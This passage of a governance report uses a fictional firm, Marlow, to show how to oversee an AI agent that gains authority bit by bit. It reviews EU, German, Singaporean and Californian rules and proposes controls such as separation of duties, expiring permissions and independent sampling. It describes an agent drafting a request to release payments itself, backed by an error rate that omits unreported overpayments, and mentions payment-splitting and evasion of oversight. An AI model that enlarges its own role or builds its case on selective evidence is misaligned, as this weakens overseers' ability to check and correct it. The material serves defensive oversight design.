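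Schnurr warns against setting the threshold too low, because many ordinary users would then become providers. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which might prefer a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because Marlow couldn't carry out a conformity assessment every time a clerk found a new use for a chatbot.

The July amendment requires original providers to share technical documentation with deployers who become providers, and to tell them about known failures. But original providers owe them nothing if they have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so they have good reason to put that condition in every contract.

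### Works councils, Singapore and frontier developers

German employees can intervene more directly, through an elected works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This would probably include an agent that logged which clerk corrected which invoice. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Because the council's right covers use as well as introduction, a new function can require a new agreement even if the council accepted the original product.

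Works councils also have limits as overseers of AI. Only a minority of German workplaces have one, and their right to a say over workplace technology protects staff from surveillance, not the firm from bad payments. Raising an agent's payment limit might not trigger it. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company's staff from using ChatGPT, partly because the staff used private accounts whose data the employer couldn't see.

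The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital industries, recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, recording who delegated authority to it, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. It also suggests requiring approval when an agent opens a system outside the scope of its work. Under that rule, Marlow's agent would need approval to connect itself to the expenses system. The rule would be less useful if the finance director widened the agent's scope a little every month, because she would have approved each step.

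The main American rule on AI developers' use of their own models is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

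Regular reports suit gradual growth better than a trigger does, because nobody has to notice when a role became bigger. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead much more of the company's research over six months of 2026. On the three-month schedule, two summaries would have been due in that time. But developers submit these summaries confidentially and need to mention such a change only if it affects catastrophic risk.

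The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models to reassess risks at points they define in advance, which could include giving a model to more users or connecting it to more tools.

| Rule | Status | Does gradual growth trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU deployers' duties | Apply from December 2027 for listed uses | Monitoring continues, but the notice to workers comes before first use |
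| EU rule on changed systems | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses | Only on a substantial modification or a change of purpose to a high-risk use, and unclear if the agent causes it |
| German works councils | In force | Often, if the new function can monitor staff |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes if the agent leaves its scope, but not clearly if people keep widening the scope |
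| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but regular summaries may reveal growth that affects catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Possibly, at points the developer has chosen |

### A starting point to measure from

Marlow could fill much of this gap by writing down the agent's role on the day it starts. The record would list the systems the agent can use, the actions it can take, the money it handles each month and the share of cases it completes without a person. A person would review the whole arrangement whenever one of these figures doubled, and at least once a year.

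Whoever reviews a request should compare it with that first record rather than with the latest approval. If the director raises the agent's payment limit by 20 percent every quarter, each increase looks modest, but eight of them take a £500 limit to about £2,150 (500 × 1.2⁸).

A review based on the size of the role also avoids arguments about intent. The agent's role might grow because the director gave an instruction, the firm took on more suppliers, or the agent made a proposal nobody had asked for. Marlow needs to know about the growth in every case, and counting payments is much easier than finding out why an agent did something.

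### The agent's request

Marlow pays 800 invoices a month, worth £500,000 in total. Of these, 500 are for less than £500 each and add up to £80,000. The agent prepares every payment and a clerk releases it, which takes about two minutes. One Friday, the agent's weekly report includes a draft request for authority to release payments under £500 itself. The draft says this would save 17 hours a month and that only two of the last 500 small payments were wrong.

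Making the suggestion is probably within the developers' rules for their models, but the draft has three faults that the director might miss:

- The agent counted errors from suppliers' complaints, and a supplier that has been paid too much may not complain.
- The £500 limit applies to each payment, so nothing limits the total.
- The agent would both prepare and release the same payments, which breaks separation of duties.

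Six controls could help Marlow handle requests like this. The table labels a control "inference" if it follows from the evidence about AI advice and approvals but isn't yet based on established practice or a published framework.

| Control | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost | How it fails | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may propose a wider role but not approve it | Deciding role | Waiting for a person | The approver relies on the agent's evidence | Established for staff; published guidance for agents |
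| Labels on AI-written business cases | Persuasion | Very little | Readers ignore them | Law for some public content; inference for internal papers |
| Permissions that expire | Integration work | Renewals, and stoppages if someone forgets | People renew out of habit | Established in IT security; inference for an agent's whole role |
| A reviewer independent of the system and its maker | Persuasion | Fees and staff time | The reviewer works from the agent's data | Established in auditing; inference for small expansions |
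| A cap on, or record of, approvals made by AI | Deciding role | Slower decisions | The firm raises the cap whenever work piles up | Established for spending limits; inference for AI approvals in general |
| Keeping staff able to do the work | None directly, but it lets the firm withdraw the agent | Practice time | Skills fade, or the workload outgrows the staff | Published proposal |

### Who approves the request

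Separation of duties is the most important control because it is the only one that directly stops an agent from enlarging its own role. The simplest way to enforce it is to give the agent a login that can't change permissions. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how Dayos, an automation company, does this with an agent that handles IT requests. The agent can reset passwords by itself. It can propose riskier repairs but needs a person's approval to carry them out. It can't change permissions at all.

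The approver also needs to have any authority she gives the agent. IMDA recommends, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. Under this rule, a clerk at Marlow who is allowed to enter invoices but not to release payments couldn't authorise the agent to release them, even if that would save her time.

Even if the director follows the correct procedure, she should refuse the request as drafted, because it would remove the separation between preparing a payment and releasing it. She could get most of the benefit in another way. The bank's software could release small payments automatically when they meet fixed conditions that the agent can't edit:

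- the payment is under £500, and so is the week's total for that supplier
- the supplier's bank details haven't changed for 60 days
- a person placed the order and confirmed the delivery
- the day's automatic payments total no more than £6,000

The weekly total would catch an agent that split a £900 payment in two. The daily total limits the loss if everything else fails, whereas the original request set no limit. If somebody who doesn't use the agent checks the bank statement once a week, at most £30,000 could be misspent in the five working days between checks.

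These conditions resemble Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal for banks and other financial firms that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses each action before the agent carries it out, and what records the firm keeps. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, even for banks. Fintech News Singapore lists initiating payments among the actions it is meant for. According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the reasoning behind SAFR is that agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene, so firms have to set the limits beforehand.

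Fixed conditions can't cover every case, so an unusual payment should go to a clerk even if it meets them all. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses a similar rule for its coding agent. Monitoring software flags suspicious commands, and a person must approve each one, even if the user has approved the same command before.

### What the approver knows

A label saying that AI wrote the request would help the director only a little. In the savings experiment, telling people that a chatbot had a conflict of interest made no measurable difference to its influence. If AI drafts most of Marlow's documents, the label will also appear on nearly everything. EU law doesn't require a label on an internal board paper. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that the labelling rule most relevant to employers covers deepfakes and AI-generated publications that inform the public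 on matters of public interest without human editorial control.

A more useful label would give the source of each number. It would read "supplier complaints, counted by the agent" beside the error rate and "two minutes per payment, estimated by the agent" beside the saving. The director could then see that nobody else had checked either figure. Labelling would take a few minutes per request, but she would still have to do something about the unchecked figures.

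She could ask a person to measure the error rate independently. The reviewer, rather than the agent, would pick 300 past payments at random and compare each with the original invoice and delivery note. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 payments would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of payments are wrong. At three minutes per payment, the check takes 15 hours, nearly as much as the new arrangement would save in its first month.

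Each possible reviewer has a drawback. The supplier's engineer wants the product to succeed. Marlow's own clerks know the invoices best, but some may fear for their jobs. An outside accountant has less at stake but charges more. A second AI system would be cheapest, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For £80,000 of small payments a month, a clerk from another part of the office is probably good enough. The director might pay for an accountant if the request covered all £500,000.

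Past payments can't show what will happen once the rules change. If a fraudster learns that Marlow pays small invoices without a person looking at them, he may start sending small invoices. So even a perfect sample isn't a reason to drop the daily limit.

### Permissions that expire

The director approves the automatic payments for three months. After that, the bank's software stops releasing them unless she renews her approval. Temporary access is already common in IT security, where an administrator may get special rights for a few hours to fix a fault.

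Expiry dates are most useful for permissions that nobody remembers granting. An agent that needed the warehouse system for one project can keep that access for years, and every leftover login makes its next expansion easier. An ordinary permission lasts until somebody finds a reason to remove it, but one with an expiry date ends unless somebody justifies keeping it.

The time spent on renewals grows quickly with the number of agents and systems. One agent with access to six systems needs 24 renewals a year if each permission lasts three months. Four agents with the same access need 96, which takes 48 hours at half an hour each. A director facing that many renewals will probably start approving them without reading. Marlow could avoid this by renewing low-risk permissions once a year and letting unused permissions lapse automatically.

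Expiry can also cause failures. If the director is on holiday when the payment permission lapses, the foundries may not get paid. The safest fallback is to return the payments to the clerks, which works only if they still know what to do and have time.

### Counting what AI approves

Marlow should also keep a monthly record of the number and value of payments released without a person's approval. Under the new arrangement, people would no longer release 500 of the firm's 800 payments, which is 62.5 percent by number but only 16 percent by value. These figures describe different risks. The share by number shows how much of the clerks' work has gone, and the share by value shows how much money depends on the automatic checks.

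The record should also cover the bank's fixed conditions, even though they aren't AI, because the agent prepares the payments they release. It should show whether a person, a fixed rule or a model made the final decision. Otherwise Marlow could replace the fixed rule with an AI reviewer and see no change in its figures.

Capping an AI system's role is a stronger control than recording it, but a cap is easier to get wrong. Suppose Marlow let AI make no more than half of all approvals. Managers could meet the target by sending people hundreds of trivial requests while AI decided the important ones. A cap on the value AI can approve is harder to evade in this way, and it would be easy to explain because firms already limit how much each manager may spend.

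No AI system should approve a wider role for itself or for another AI system. This is stricter than separation of duties alone, which would let one agent approve another's request. The stricter rule makes sense while nobody knows how often two models make the same mistakes, and role changes should be rare enough for people to handle.

The record can fail because nobody reads it. At Marlow, the finance director could present the two percentages to the board each quarter, alongside the figures from the day the agent started. A larger firm could give the job to its internal auditors.

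### Keeping the ability to take over

The director can't in practice withdraw the agent's permission if her staff no longer know how to make the payments. IMDA advises firms to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and work exposure to keep their basic skills. It points out that agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that new staff usually learn from.

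Marlow could have two clerks make the payments without the agent for one day each quarter. That takes eight days of staff time a year, or about 60 hours. The practice days should include awkward cases, such as a supplier that has changed banks or one invoice for three deliveries. Clerks who practise only on easy invoices may not cope when the agent fails.

If the agent helped Marlow expand until the firm received 4,000 invoices a month, even two well-trained clerks couldn't process them all by hand. They could still keep the firm running if they knew which payments had to go out that week and which could wait. A written list of essential suppliers, kept on paper or somewhere else the agent doesn't control, would help them decide and cost almost nothing.

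This control makes mistakes easier to reverse, though it doesn't prevent an agent from gaining a wider role. It also strengthens the director's bargaining position with the supplier, which can't raise its price as freely if Marlow can manage for a few months without the product.

### What the controls would cost Marlow

In the first year, the new arrangement would save the clerks about 200 hours. The controls would use up around half of that:

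| Control | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Checking 300 past payments | 15 |
| Checking the bank statement, half an hour a week | 26 |
| Renewing the permission four times | 2 |
| Practice days | 60 |
| **Total** | **103** |

This is a lot of time for a small firm. But Marlow would need the practice days anyway, because the agent already does the matching that clerks used to do. Not counting those days, the oversight takes 43 hours, a little over a fifth of the time saved. A larger firm would use a smaller share, because the check needs only 300 payments whether a firm makes 500 small payments a month or 50,000.

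The director can also use the total to decide which requests deserve this much attention. If an agent asks to sort incoming invoices into folders, she can say yes immediately, since anyone can move a misplaced invoice back. The full set of controls is for requests that involve money, permissions or decisions about people.

### Delay, unapproved tools and routine signatures

Critics of oversight can reasonably say that controls delay useful tools. Six weeks of review would take about 25 hours of clerks' time at Marlow, which is worth spending to guard against a £30,000 loss. Delay is harder to justify where waiting does more harm. If a hospital spends a year reviewing an agent that finds dangerous drug combinations, patients may suffer injuries that the agent would have prevented. Overseers should count that harm too, and should judge an agent against the people who do the work now. If clerks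 get 2 percent of payments wrong, rejecting an agent that gets 1 percent wrong would be unreasonable.

The EU's own experience supports the complaint. Rules that take effect before anybody knows how to follow them cause delay without adding much safety. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months because standards and national authorities weren't ready, and acknowledged in the amendment that this lack of readiness had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because of the burden on smaller firms.

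Firms can reduce delay by starting small instead of waiting for every control to be ready. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. Rajah & Tann report that GovTech used this phase to build central logging, test its defences against attacks and reduce the load on the people approving the agents' actions. Marlow could begin with automatic payments under £100 to its ten oldest suppliers.

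Strict controls may also push staff towards unapproved tools, since many people already use AI at work whether or not their employer does. A clerk who has to wait two months for an approved agent may paste invoices into a private chatbot instead, leaving Marlow with no log of the chatbot's answers. The best remedy is to approve low-risk tools quickly, so that staff have less reason to hide what they use.

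Unapproved tools weaken some controls much more than others. A chatbot that a clerk uses without approval has no access to Marlow's bank account, so limits on logins and payments still hold when staff ignore the firm's policy. But the clerk can copy the chatbot's argument into a business case under her own name, or approve whatever payments it recommends. Labels and records of AI use depend on her honesty, so Marlow shouldn't rely on them to protect its money.

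The most serious objection is that human approval can become a formality, as it seems to have for many users of coding agents. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. If the director has to sign every small payment, she will soon sign with little scrutiny.

Those users were much more willing to reject a whole plan than a single command, so people seem to pay more attention when there is a real decision to make. Marlow should therefore use fixed rules for small payments and save the director's attention for changes to the rules. She could also review all of the agent's proposals together once a quarter, because an agent that makes a slightly different proposal every Friday has 52 chances a year to reach her when she is too busy to consider it carefully.

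Marlow can also test whether the approver is paying attention. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and an auditor could include one deliberately flawed request each quarter, such as a proposal whose savings don't add up. An approver who noticed only half of these flaws would have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four in a year. If she misses two or three, the firm should give her fewer requests or more time, or find another approver. The auditor must be able to withdraw the flawed request before it takes effect, and the agent shouldn't write it.
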